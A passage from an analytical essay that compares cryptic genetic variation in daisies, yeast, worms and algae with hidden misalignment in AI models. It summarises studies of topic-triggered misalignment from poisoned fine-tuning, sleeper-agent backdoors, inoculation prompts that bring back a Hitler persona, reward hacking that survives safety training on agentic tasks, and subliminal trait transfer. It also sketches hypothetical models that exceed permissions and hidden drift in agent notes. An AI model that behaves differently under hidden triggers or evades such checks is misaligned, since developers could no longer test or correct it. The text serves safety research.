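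The cue can be a topic as well as a format. The same team fine-tuned models on recipes that included a poisonous ingredient whenever the dish contained fish. After fine-tuning with 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", and 8.7% were misaligned when the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. The model answered a standard test of truthfulness as accurately as before fine-tuning. A developer who had never seen the recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

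### Harmless training afterwards

A developer might instead discover the problem late and try to train it away. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 harmless chat examples. After all 10,000, misaligned answers to the standard questions had almost disappeared. With the coding instruction, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

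The researchers warn, correctly, that such a model passes its safety tests while remaining conditionally misaligned. But comparing odds gives a more favourable picture of what the extra training did. The first row of the table comes from the original study of emergent misalignment, and the last column shows the factor by which the coding cue multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer.

| GPT-4o fine-tuned on | Standard questions | With a coding cue | Odds multiplied by |
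|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% | about 7 |
| Chat mixed with 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% | at least 70 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | about 0.04% | 0.41% | about 10 |

Mixing made the model far more sensitive to the cue. Later training left that sensitivity roughly unchanged and cut the odds of misalignment several-hundredfold in both settings, which looks more like incomplete removal than covering. The comparison is rough because the first row used different prompts and the 0.41% represents only about ten of 2,400 answers.

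Some planted tendencies are harder to remove. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agent" models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke it. But Hubinger's team created the trigger deliberately, whereas the triggers in models trained on insecure code arose by accident.

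### Inoculation prompts

An inoculation prompt is an instruction that asks for or excuses bad behaviour during training. The aim is for the model to link the behaviour to the instruction, so that it behaves well once developers remove the instruction.

Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They confirmed that this training prevents misalignment on the standard questions when there is no system prompt. But misaligned answers returned under harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on ordinary GPT-4.1 or on copies trained on secure code.

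Giving the model a good reason for the bad behaviour produced a similar result. In the original study, models did not become broadly misaligned if the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. When the new study put its questions in a similar educational frame, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o did so 0.3% of the time. The same data can therefore leave a conditional tendency in one model and almost none in another.

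The experiment most relevant to cryptic variation used ten copies of GPT-4.1 that differed only in random seed. Their training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, among 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual reply format. When researchers later asked for the model's name in that format, models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

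Dubiński and colleagues added the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" when training the ten copies. This suppressed the persona in nine of them, and they excluded the tenth. With no system prompt, four copies never claimed to be Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of replies. With the exact training prompt, the copies made the claim in nearly every reply. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never made the claim and others made it 90% of the time. The researchers collected 1,000 replies from each copy under each prompt, so sampling luck cannot explain the differences between copies.

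The exact training prompt therefore moved the copies together, as the common-fault view predicts, while the prompt about being funny spread them over almost the whole range, as the stored-difference view predicts. The training prompt never varied, so the data did not determine which of its words mattered. This underspecification is a plausible reason for the result, since one copy might have linked the persona to "roleplaying" while another linked it to the whole sentence. In the twin study, by contrast, the post-training seed had little effect on which jailbreaks succeeded.

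The result shows that copies of a large model can have big hidden differences, but not that such differences are common. The persona was artificial, and the models were trained on each of its 90 examples seven times. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every copy, and the persona returned only under prompts very close to the one used in training.

### What weakens the conditional tendency

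Models seem to acquire a weaker conditional tendency when they train on their own answers than on another model's. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B answer trivia questions under a prompt that asked for obviously wrong answers. They then trained GPT-4.1 on either its own answers or Qwen's, with the same prompt. When tested with that prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the eight open questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% of the time after training on Qwen's. The version trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers under a harmless variant of the prompt or one with the opposite meaning.

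This may be because a model that already gives wrong answers when asked to has little to learn from examples of itself doing so, whereas learning from another model's answers requires a larger change. In further tests on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, conditional misalignment rose as the training answers became less likely to have come from the model itself. But training a model on its own answers is an unreliable remedy, since it helped DeepSeek substantially and did not help Qwen.

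Including reasoning in the training data may also reduce misalignment. When the team trained DeepSeek on Qwen's written reasoning followed by its answers, misalignment under the training prompt was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning. They suggest that the reasoning explains away the bad behaviour, for instance by saying that the user wants a wrong answer. But the rate was still only 6.3% when they deleted the reasoning and kept just the markers around it, so most of the reduction must have another cause, such as the format or a difference in the answers themselves.

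### Safe in chat, unsafe as an agent

Most of these experiments use unusual prompts that a developer might never encounter. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a change more like a real deployment shift. They started with models that had learned to reward hack (exploit flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task) and had also become misaligned more generally. They then gave the models ordinary safety training, which used chat-like prompts and rewarded responses that people preferred.

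Dubiński and colleagues report that this training reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks with tools. The trigger was the kind of work that developers increasingly want models to do, rather than an odd phrase.

Inoculation worked better in the same study, reducing emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues suggest it worked better there than in their own experiments because MacDiarmid's models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning, and because reward hacking may have weaker links to evil characters than Nazism or insecure code does. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead edited the prompts of finished attempts and trained on those, misalignment persisted, especially on agentic tests.

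The 70% figure is the highest across the tests, and the models had learned the bad behaviour before their safety training. But the result shows that training on one kind of task can leave behaviour on another kind largely unchanged.

### Reports that training removed the tendency

In some studies, further training seemed to remove the tendency, as in the reversal by Wang and colleagues described earlier. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) describes misaligned "student" models that reached the alignment level of an aligned "teacher" after training on its output. For each kind of misaligned training, the researchers tested the students on several kinds of task. This is a wider check than a single set of general questions, though it could still miss a cue that nobody thought to include. The researchers suggest that the models' extensive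 safety training before the experiment may help explain the result.

That suggestion matters because an aligned model that picks up a bad habit late may have earlier good behaviour to return to. A tendency that arises in pretraining, before any safety training, might be harder to remove.

Claims of quick removal also depend on the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. When the researchers controlled for a superficial feature of the data while preserving its meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Changes in the models' internal activity rose and fell throughout, whether behaviour was improving or getting worse. So a model may look realigned or permanently misaligned because of features of the examples that are unrelated to values.

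Examining a model's internal activity may help to find prompts that bring bad behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examines why some prompts are stronger triggers than others after inoculation, and proposes comparing the internal activity that the prompts produce. This would help most when the developer knows what the harmful training data contained, and would be less useful for finding a tendency that nobody planted.

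### Release without a buffer

Training may suppress some hidden misbehaviour until conditions change, but this description may not fit every case. Biologists have often described cryptic variation as suppressed in this way. Paaby and Rockman (2014), in *Cryptic genetic variation*, note that in theory it could be a store of useful differences or a pool of harmful alleles that need constant suppression.

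*The Population Genetic Theory of Hidden Variation and Genetic Robustness* (Hermisson and Wagner, 2004) argues that stress or a major mutation should be expected to release hidden differences whenever an allele's effect depends on other genes or on the environment, even if no buffer against mutations has evolved. This challenges biologists' earlier view that such releases are evidence that the normal state evolved to resist mutations.

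A population can become more varied in new conditions because of which alleles past selection has left in it. If selection has favoured the same visible form for many generations, it has removed most alleles with large effects under the usual conditions and kept those with small effects. New conditions then strengthen the effects of some alleles and weaken the effects of others. Because few strong alleles are left to weaken and many weak ones can strengthen, variation increases overall. This would happen even if new mutations had the same average effect in both conditions.

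In the book chapter *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness*, Hermisson and Wagner argue that this bias could easily account for all the classic results, including Waddington's flies, if interactions between genes vary enough. They found signs of such interactions in every case where biologists had suspected canalization. The threshold explanation of Waddington's results hides the problem because it assumes a single underlying factor. With only one factor, a new condition that exposes old differences must also make the trait more sensitive to new differences, but with two or more, the trait can become more sensitive to one factor and less sensitive to another.

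One exception among the older experiments supports their argument. Gibson and van Helden (1997) measured the halteres, a fly's small balancing organs, in normal flies and in flies with a mutation in the gene *Ubx*. The flies came from different populations, which selection had not pushed towards a common form. The mutation did not increase the variation between lines.

Stabilizing selection may not produce buffering in the way biologists usually assume, either. In a mathematical model by Hermisson, Hansen and Wagner (2003), it generally did not canalize the trait. It mainly buffered genes that mutate often, which often left other genes less buffered.

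### Yeast without the filter

To test whether a gene buffers mutations, researchers need mutations that selection has not filtered. They can get these from a mutation-accumulation experiment, which starts many lines from one ancestor and repeatedly reduces each line to a single individual, so that harmful mutations can persist by luck.

In *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness to, New Mutations*, Richardson, Uppendahl and colleagues (2013) used 79 yeast lines that had been separate for about 2,062 generations. They made a copy of each line without *HTZ1*, a gene that affects how cells package DNA and which genes they use, so each line and its copy differed only in that gene. They then photographed the cells and reduced measurements of their shapes to 33 independent variables.

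*HTZ1* was a good candidate for a buffer, because genetically identical yeast cells vary more in shape without it. The new experiment confirmed this on all 33 measures. But deleting the gene did not make the lines differ more from one another overall. The differences between lines clearly rose on four measures, fell on five and showed no clear change on the other 24. *HTZ1* therefore protects cells against small random disturbances but not against mutations. This is a reason not to assume that if an AI model's answers hardly change when users reword a question, its sibling models will answer similarly.

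The deletion did affect the lines differently, however. To see how this is possible when the overall spread stays the same, let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations between lines before and after the deletion, and r the correlation between the lines' values before and after. The variance of the change is then:

variance of change = (s₂ − s₁)² + 2s₁s₂(1 − r)

The first term measures how much the lines spread apart or draw together. The second measures how much they change order, which Richardson and colleagues call crossing. For the typical measure, crossing accounted for 99.9% of the variation in how lines responded.

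Suppose five AI variants take unauthorized actions in 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of office tasks. On programming tasks, the same variants might have rates of 4%, 1%, 5%, 2% and 3%. The average and the spread are the same in both settings, so no hidden variation has been released, but the office results would not help someone choose which variant to trust with programming.

Other yeast experiments also show that a disturbance can hide differences as well as reveal them. *The complex underpinnings of genetic background effects* describes a cross between two strains, tested with seven different gene deletions in each of ten environments. Across the 70 combinations, the change in the population's variance closely tracked whether the deletion strengthened or weakened more of the existing genetic effects (rank correlation 0.84). Even HSP90 can both hide and reveal differences. In a survey of 102 yeast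 strains cited by Richardson and colleagues, 44 of the genetic effects on growth that depended on HSP90 appeared at its normal level and 63 at a reduced level.

### What the yeast lines imply for AI models

The same bias can arise when developers choose models by their test results. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 variants. One in ten misbehaves in chat and, independently, one in ten misbehaves in agent work. The developer tests only chat and rejects the 100 that misbehave there. Of the 900 that remain, none misbehaves in chat but about 90 misbehave as agents. The chat test didn't change these 90 models, but it could look as if a safety measure had been suppressing their misbehavior and then failed. If the developer had tested only agent work, about 90 of the surviving models would have misbehaved in chat.

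So a model can misbehave after a deployment shift even if training was not suppressing anything, because testing in one environment leaves in place any tendency that is harmless there. The models would still be dangerous in the new environment, and their differences would still be cryptic in the geneticists' sense, but no buffer would have been hiding them.

Safety training differs from this example because it changes each model's weights instead of choosing among models. It could therefore act as a real buffer, but showing this requires measurements before and after training. Dubiński and colleagues have such evidence for GPT-4o, since they knew which tendency they had planted and how often it appeared without a remedy. MacDiarmid and colleagues also measured misalignment before safety training, so the 70% that remained on some agentic tests was misbehaviour that training had failed to remove,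 not misbehaviour that training had covered and the new tasks then released. When a deployed model misbehaves in a new job, its developer seldom has a comparable measurement from before safety training.

An AI version of the yeast experiment would compare a model before and after safety training. Researchers would apply the same set of small random weight changes to both versions, keep every altered copy regardless of its test scores, and measure how much behaviour varies within each group under familiar and new conditions. If safety training buffers hidden differences, copies of the safety-trained model should vary less. Equal variation would suggest that training shifted the model's average behaviour without making it more resistant to change.

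If safety training covers tendencies, anything that weakens the cover could expose them, such as later fine-tuning or a prompt that resembles old training data, so developers should check for them after every change to the model. If the training never affected the behaviour, protecting that training would not help, and developers would need to train and test models on the new kind of work.

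## Do hidden differences grow over successive models?

A hidden tendency that survives safety training may disappear when the developer replaces the model, or later models may inherit it and add differences of their own. The fifth premise of the stored-difference view requires that later models inherit such tendencies. Biologists' theory of how silent mutations accumulate helps show when AI lineages should grow apart.

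### How much hidden variation a population holds

Hidden variation depends on a population's size, its mutation rate and the share of mutations with conditional effects. In the neutral account, where chance alone decides which silent mutations spread, the three are multiplied together. Size here means the effective size N, which is the size of an idealized population that would lose variety by chance as fast as the real one does. N can be far smaller than the actual number of individuals if few of them leave offspring.

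The formula is easiest to derive for organisms that reproduce by copying themselves. If we trace two members of a population back to their latest common ancestor, the search takes N generations on average. Along each of the two lines of descent, U new mutations arise per generation, and a share c of them are cryptic. On average, the two individuals therefore differ by this many hidden mutations:

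2 × N × U × c

The answer is 20 if the effective population size is 10,000, there is one new mutation per 100 births, and one mutation in ten has conditional effects.

By contrast, individuals from two populations that separated t generations ago have since gained 2 × t × U × c hidden differences, whatever the size of either population, because each line of descent collects mutations at the same rate. Two populations can therefore differ a great deal in hidden ways even if each is nearly uniform. For example, two distantly related nematode worms, *Caenorhabditis elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus*, build the vulva from the same cells but use different chemical signals to start the process. Biologists call this developmental system drift.

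### One parent per generation

AI developers usually train several candidates, pick one, copy it for release and build the next model from it. The effective population size is then about one, however many copies are running. Few models become parents even when anyone may build on them. In a family tree that Laufer and colleagues reconstructed, IBM's open model Granite 3.1 had eighteen direct descendants on Hugging Face, and only two of these had descendants of their own.

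A hidden tendency can therefore drift over successive models while variants trained from the same parent stay similar. Suppose the tendency is the log-odds that a model exceeds its permissions in a kind of job that the tests leave out, and each update changes it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variances of independent changes add up, so after ten updates the variance between separate lineages is 10 × 0.3² = 0.9, and the standard deviation is 0.95. Variants trained from the latest parent differ only by the last update, so the standard deviation among them is 0.3.

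If the average lineage exceeds its permissions in 10% of these jobs, a lineage one standard deviation above average does so in about 22%, and one a standard deviation below does so in about 4%. Among siblings, the corresponding rates are 13% and 8%. A developer who compared only siblings would underestimate how much its model might differ from another company's model or from its own ancestor.

This growth continues only if each model keeps all of its parent's deviation. Suppose each model keeps 0.8 of it and adds a new random change with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance V stops growing when V = 0.8² × V + 0.3², which gives V = 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

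| Updates | Spread between lineages, all deviation kept | Spread between lineages, 0.8 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 1.90 | 0.50 |

The spread would level off at 0.69 if each model kept 0.9 of the previous model's deviation, and at about 2.1 if it kept 0.99. The share kept falls below one only if something pulls the tendency back, and deliberate correction can't do this for a tendency that nobody measures. Starting each model from the same old base would. Pretraining a new model from scratch would cut the share nearly to zero, but the new run would bring its own deviation, and in the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, separate pretraining runs differed far more than twins did.

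The example also assumes that changes have no preferred direction. Laufer and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same parent have more similar labels than parent and child do. To see what this pattern would imply in the drift model, suppose every update adds the same change m as well as its own random change. The average squared difference between two siblings is 2 × 0.3², because the shared change cancels out, while between parent and child it is m² + 0.3². Siblings are closer only if m is larger than 0.3, in which case ten updates would move lineages by more than 3 on average but spread them by only 0.95. This would be a mean shift, as the common-fault view predicts. The labels did change in consistent directions, for instance from many languages towards English only, but nobody has shown that values do.

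### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model inherits its parent's tendencies if a developer copies the weights and trains further. Many models learn from another model's output instead, and it is less obvious what they inherit. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from a teacher model to a student through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a teacher that it loved cats and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then tended to name the cat as its favourite animal. They found similar results with computer code and written reasoning.

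Their explanation relies on teacher and student starting from the same weights. In a simplified version, the teacher's weights differ from that starting point by a small change Δ, which changes its outputs by JΔ, where J describes how outputs respond to weights. When the student takes a small step towards those outputs, its weights change in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of the two weight changes is therefore proportional to |JΔ|², which cannot be negative. So imitating the teacher on any subject either moves the student's weights broadly towards the teacher's or leaves them unchanged. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because its J is then different.

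Traits can transfer between models without a shared start, although Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer them between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with small models whose pretraining histories they could compare. The table gives results for Pythia, a family of open models. The middle column shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the last shows the median increase among those students.

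| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs, but only 14% of those students beat every control. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so ordinary training on numbers might transfer less.

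A shared base gave no consistent advantage under another method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each next token. With this method, preferences for animals passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Developers increasingly use it. If it also carries values, it would act like migration in biology, which makes separate populations more alike through interbreeding. A student that learns from another company's model would inherit some of its tendencies, bringing the two lineages closer together.

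Tang and colleagues also found that teachers with equally strong preferences can pass them on to different degrees. They trained some teachers to love bears using invented documents, with the relevant statements at either the beginning or the end. Both kinds of teacher were about equally biased, but those trained with the statements at the beginning passed on much less of the bias. Testing a model's own preferences therefore doesn't fully show how strongly it will pass them on.

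Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest with an intermediate number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports the effect only under low-rank training. It attributes the effect to the student learning a steering vector, a fixed addition to the model's internal activity that pushes it towards the trait. Tang and colleagues, however, observed transfer in one small Pythia model when they trained all the weights.

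A trait passed from one model to another may appear mainly under conditions like those in training. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The training used the default system prompt for Qwen, the student's model family. With that prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%.

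### A trait over ten generations

These experiments cover a single step from teacher to student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through three lineages of ten generations each. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on text about owls and had it continue 30,000 number sequences. After removing any output that contained words, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and that copy produced the numbers for the next generation.

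The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, so after the first step each generation kept about 90% of the previous rate on average. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These rates are not in log-odds, but the pattern resembles the case in which spread levels off. Vo and colleagues report that Roe and colleagues followed seven traits in a similar design, and that these also decayed or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing became worse.

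The trait also became partly hidden. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls. But their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction typical of the owl-loving teachers in the other lineages. When the researchers added the average difference for one of these students to the original model's activity, the original model began to mention owls without any system prompt. A lineage could therefore carry a tendency that a change of prompt hides.

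The chains do not show how often this happens, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models for the large share of their output that passed the filter. In a fourth lineage, the teacher mostly answered in words, so little of its output reached the next generation and the trait was lost. More importantly, the experiment measured how a planted trait fades, not whether new hidden differences arise and add up.

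Some evidence on new differences comes from models trained repeatedly on their own text. *Break Step* (2026) reports that five of eight models drifted slowly over three generations, while the other three lost coherence. For one of the five, the researchers compared a chain that restarted from the base model each generation with a chain that fine-tuned the previous generation. The two had drifted equally far by the third generation and stayed level until the fifth, so inheriting weights added no measurable drift.

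*Break Step* also shows that successive changes may not be independent, although the drift example assumes they are. In one set of models, phrases became less varied when every generation used the same random seed to produce its training text, and the loss disappeared when each generation used a new seed. If ten changes of 0.3 all went the same way, a lineage would move by 3.0. But the study measured the quality and variety of text, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on values.

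### Drift that nobody detects

Researchers at Redwood Research argue that selection never removes undetected drift. In their scenario, agents change through memory, such as notes that an agent may keep for months and pass to its successors. If a change in the agent's aims spoils its work, someone will probably notice and correct the notes. If the change has no visible effect, later agents work from the uncorrected notes. On this argument, hidden changes accumulate because correction removes only the visible ones.

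The argument is right about selection, but a hidden change may fail to spread even if nobody removes it. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and passes one agent's notes, picked without regard to any hidden change, to the whole next generation. A change that arose in one agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of being passed on. Chance also doesn't favour bad changes, since a hidden change can as easily make an agent more careful as less careful.

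Another reply is that a tendency can disappear without anyone detecting it. Clearing an agent's notes erases both harmful and harmless changes, and a fresh copy of the base model lacks some of what its predecessor acquired. In the experiment by Vo and colleagues, mentions of owls fell by almost four-fifths even though nobody selected against them. Redwood's argument is strongest for agents that run for a long time without a reset. It would be stronger still if the hidden change helped the agent do well on visible tasks, because developers would favour it without knowing.

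### A hidden effect that spread with a useful one

A hidden difference has developed in a laboratory worm. Duveau and Félix (2012), in *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation*, compared N2, the standard laboratory strain of *C. elegans*, with a wild strain. Both normally build the vulva from three cells. When the researchers weakened the signal that recruits these cells, N2 recruited fewer than the wild strain. A change to one amino acid in the protein made by the gene *nath-10* accounted for about half of the difference. At normal signal strength, neither version of the gene caused vulval defects.

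The N2 version probably arose in the laboratory between the late 1950s and 1968. It also increases the number of sperm by about 10%, which gives the worms more offspring. Duveau and Félix started cultures with equal numbers of N2 worms and worms with the older version. After about 12 generations, the older version's share had fallen to 4.5%, which implies an advantage for N2 of about 26% per generation. In strains that matched N2 more closely, the advantage was about 10%, so a neighbouring mutation may explain part of the first figure. They say they cannot prove that the new version spread as an adaptation to laboratory life, but their experiments show that a cryptic effect can spread by selection, not only by chance.

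A weak link of this kind could outweigh random drift in AI models. Suppose a developer trains ten candidates at each update and keeps the one with the highest test score. Suppose also that the score has a 0.3 correlation with the hidden tendency in the earlier example, perhaps because agents that skip confirmations more readily finish slightly more tasks. The best of ten scores averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so each choice raises the hidden tendency by about 0.3 × 1.54 × 0.3 = 0.14. After ten updates it has risen by 1.4, and an average lineage that at first exceeded its permissions in 10% of jobs now does so in about 31%.

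Whether this would make lineages differ depends on what the tests reward. If skipping confirmations raises scores at every company, all lineages move the same way, as the common-fault view holds. If different companies' tests favour different hidden tendencies, the gap between lineages grows in proportion to the number of updates, faster than it would under random drift.

### Are weights inherited like genes?

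One objection to such comparisons is that weights are not inherited in units, as genes are. Organisms inherit DNA in long stretches, so a harmful allele can spread because it sits beside a useful one, a process geneticists call hitchhiking. Training adjusts each weight according to that weight's own effect on the error, so a harmful weight cannot persist for long just because it sits beside a useful one.

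The objection is a good reason not to count changed weights as if they were mutations, so the drift example measures changes in behaviour instead. Harmful tendencies could still spread with useful ones. A developer choosing between finished models must take or leave each one whole, so the best-scoring candidate brings all its hidden tendencies with it. The *nath-10* result does not depend on neighbouring genes either, since a single change caused both the visible and the hidden effect. One weight could likewise affect both tested and untested behaviour.

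### More environments, less hidden variation

A developer could also reduce hidden differences by requiring models to perform under a wider range of conditions. In *Genetic and environmental factors affecting cryptic variations in gene regulatory networks*, Iwasaki, Tsuda and Kawata (2013) simulated populations of organisms with 20 genes each. Every organism encountered one to six environments in its lifetime and needed a different pattern of gene activity in each. After 20,000 generations, they exposed the population to an unfamiliar environment and counted how many more distinct forms appeared than under normal conditions.

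Larger populations and higher mutation rates produced more hidden variation, as the neutral formula predicts. Stronger selection for the ideal form reduced visible variation but had no detectable effect on hidden variation. Each additional environment reduced hidden variation by about 4.5 forms on average. An organism that has to cope with more environments uses more of its gene network under ordinary conditions, so fewer mutations stay hidden.

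If AI models behave like the simulated organisms, raising the pass mark on existing tests would do little to reduce hidden differences, while adding new kinds of work would do more. But the simulations also showed an opposing effect. Organisms that met more environments evolved larger and denser networks, which can hold more hidden variation. The counterpart in AI development would be that models built for a wider range of work also tend to be larger. Iwasaki and colleagues note that some other simulations had predicted the reverse of their main result, and suggest that those studies measured something different.

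How often developers run the wider tests also matters. In a biological population, a harmful hidden mutation can take over if the conditions that expose it occur less often than about once in the time it takes to trace two individuals back to a common ancestor. That time may be thousands of generations in a large population, but it is a single generation for a developer who keeps one parent model at a time, because every later model descends from the candidate the developer picks. Developers would therefore have to run the wider tests at every update.

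## Do new tasks, tools and autonomy widen the differences, and suddenly?

The sixth premise of the stored-difference view is that a change in deployment makes many hidden differences take effect at once. The HSP90 experiments show that this can happen when something disrupts a protein that many processes need. Giving a finished model a new job doesn't break anything inside it, so experiments that move healthy organisms into new surroundings are a closer comparison, and their results are mixed.

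### Daisies on Mount Etna

Walter, Monro and colleagues (2026), in *Increased adaptive potential in novel environments can be predicted from genetic variance*, studied two Sicilian daisies. One grows on Mount Etna mostly below 1,500 metres, and the other grows on lava flows above 2,000 metres. The team bred 202 families and planted 19,232 seeds at 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 metres, so each species also grew at the other's home site, the one most unlike its own. They recorded which seedlings survived the summer and how many days each took to grow ten leaves. They estimated genetic variance from how closely seedlings with the same father resembled one another.

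At each species' home elevation, its families survived about equally well, so genetic variance in survival was near zero. The variance was clearly higher at the foreign elevation. In the low-elevation species, it rose steadily with elevation. In the high-elevation species, it stayed near zero at most sites and rose only at 500 metres, where the fewest seedlings survived. The release of variation was therefore gradual in the first species and seemed more sudden in the second, although four elevations are too few to locate a threshold.

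The same move that exposed differences in one trait concealed them in development time. Genetic variance in development time was more than twice as high within each species' native range as at the edge of the range or the foreign site, where it was close to zero. Part of this loss may be an artefact, because seedlings that died before growing ten leaves were not measured. Walter and colleagues think this could affect only the low-elevation species.

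In both species, families that developed faster at home tended to survive better at the foreign elevation. This link was clear when the team compared families, but not in the stricter test, which compared fathers. Survival at home could not have predicted survival at the foreign elevation, because families hardly differed in it. If AI models were similar, the best warning of how a variant will behave with more autonomy might be some visible habit in ordinary work, rather than its rate of misconduct there, which is close to zero for every variant.

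*Hidden genetic variation in plasticity* (2023), an earlier experiment with the low-elevation species, measured fitness by how much the plants flowered. Average fitness fell by 87% in the new environment, while genetic variance in fitness tripled. The genotypes that did best there did worst at the native site. In the 2026 experiment, by contrast, the low-elevation families that survived best at one elevation generally survived best at the others, with genetic correlations above 0.7. So how well performance at home predicts performance elsewhere may depend on whether researchers measure survival or flowering.

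### Locusts in the cold and algae in salt

The result for survival was nearly the reverse in the desert locust. Chapuis, Pélissié and colleagues (2021), in *Additive genetic variance for traits least related to fitness increases with environmental stress*, reared the offspring of 15 mothers at either 34 °C or 26.5 °C and measured ten traits. Genetic variance rose markedly in three: the green colouring of the young locusts and two ratios of body measurements. The heritability of green colouring (the share of its variation due to genes) rose from 0.40 to 0.96, while that of survival to adulthood hardly changed, from 0.26 to 0.27.

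Chapuis and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely each trait is tied to survival and reproduction. Strong selection on body weight and survival has left little hidden variation in them, whereas green colour and head shape matter less, at least in a laboratory, and had more variation to reveal. The daisies seem not to fit this explanation, because they did reveal hidden variation in survival.

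The daisy and locust results are easier to reconcile if one compares average survival. The daisies survived much less well away from home, but about half the locusts reached adulthood at both temperatures. The cold did not make survival harder for the locusts, so there was no reason for differences in their ability to survive to appear. Wild locusts also meet similar cold in winter, so the variation it exposed was not cryptic in the strict sense. With a sample of just 256 adults, Chapuis and colleagues could reliably detect only large genetic effects.

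Both experiments compared a few distinct conditions. A better way to look for sudden changes is to increase one stress in small steps, as Kraemer, Morgan and colleagues (2016) did in *Fitness effects of new mutations in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii across two stress gradients*. They used 29 lines of a single-celled alga, descended from two ancestors. The lines had accumulated mutations for about 1,000 generations with almost no selection. They grew every line at seven levels of salt and seven of phosphate, a nutrient. The highest salt level slowed growth by 84%, and the lowest phosphate level by 65%.

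The genetic variation among the lines did not change systematically along either gradient. Only the lines from one of the two ancestors differed in how they responded to stress, and only in salt. The spread among these lines changed more between salt levels that were further apart. Kraemer and colleagues conclude that stress may release hidden variation, but mainly in nearly lethal conditions.

The missing selection may explain the weak result. On Hermisson and Wagner's account, variation rises in new conditions because past selection has removed the alleles that had strong effects in the old conditions. The algae had not gone through such selection, so the account predicts no general rise. The daisies came from wild populations that had gone through many generations of selection in their home habitat. AI models that have passed release tests are more like the daisies in this respect, which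 is a reason to give the algae result less weight.

The algae also show how much depends on the unit of measurement. Kraemer and colleagues found that stress did not seem to magnify the effects of the mutations on growth rate per hour, but high salt did magnify their effects on fitness per generation. Suppose a mutant grows 0.002 per hour more slowly than its ancestor in every condition. If the ancestor grows at 0.050 per hour in ordinary conditions and 0.008 in salt, the mutant's disadvantage per generation is 0.002 × ln 2 / 0.050, or about 3%, in ordinary conditions and about 17% in salt, because a generation takes about six times as long in salt.

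### The average over many studies

Individual studies disagree, so the surveys matter more. *Does the definition of a novel environment affect the ability to detect cryptic genetic variation?* (Riley, Oostra and Plaistow, 2023) combined 37 comparisons from 21 studies of 20 species. Each comparison measured the total genetic variance of several traits in a population's ancestral environment and in a new one. The average change was 0.02 standardized units, with a 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.36, so the survey found no clear average increase in genetic variance in new environments.

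However, sampling error explained only about 4% of the variation among the 37 results, so some new environments raised genetic variance and others lowered it. Riley and colleagues tried to explain this by separating conditions that a population had never met, such as a new predator, from more extreme versions of familiar ones, such as greater heat. They detected no difference between the two groups.

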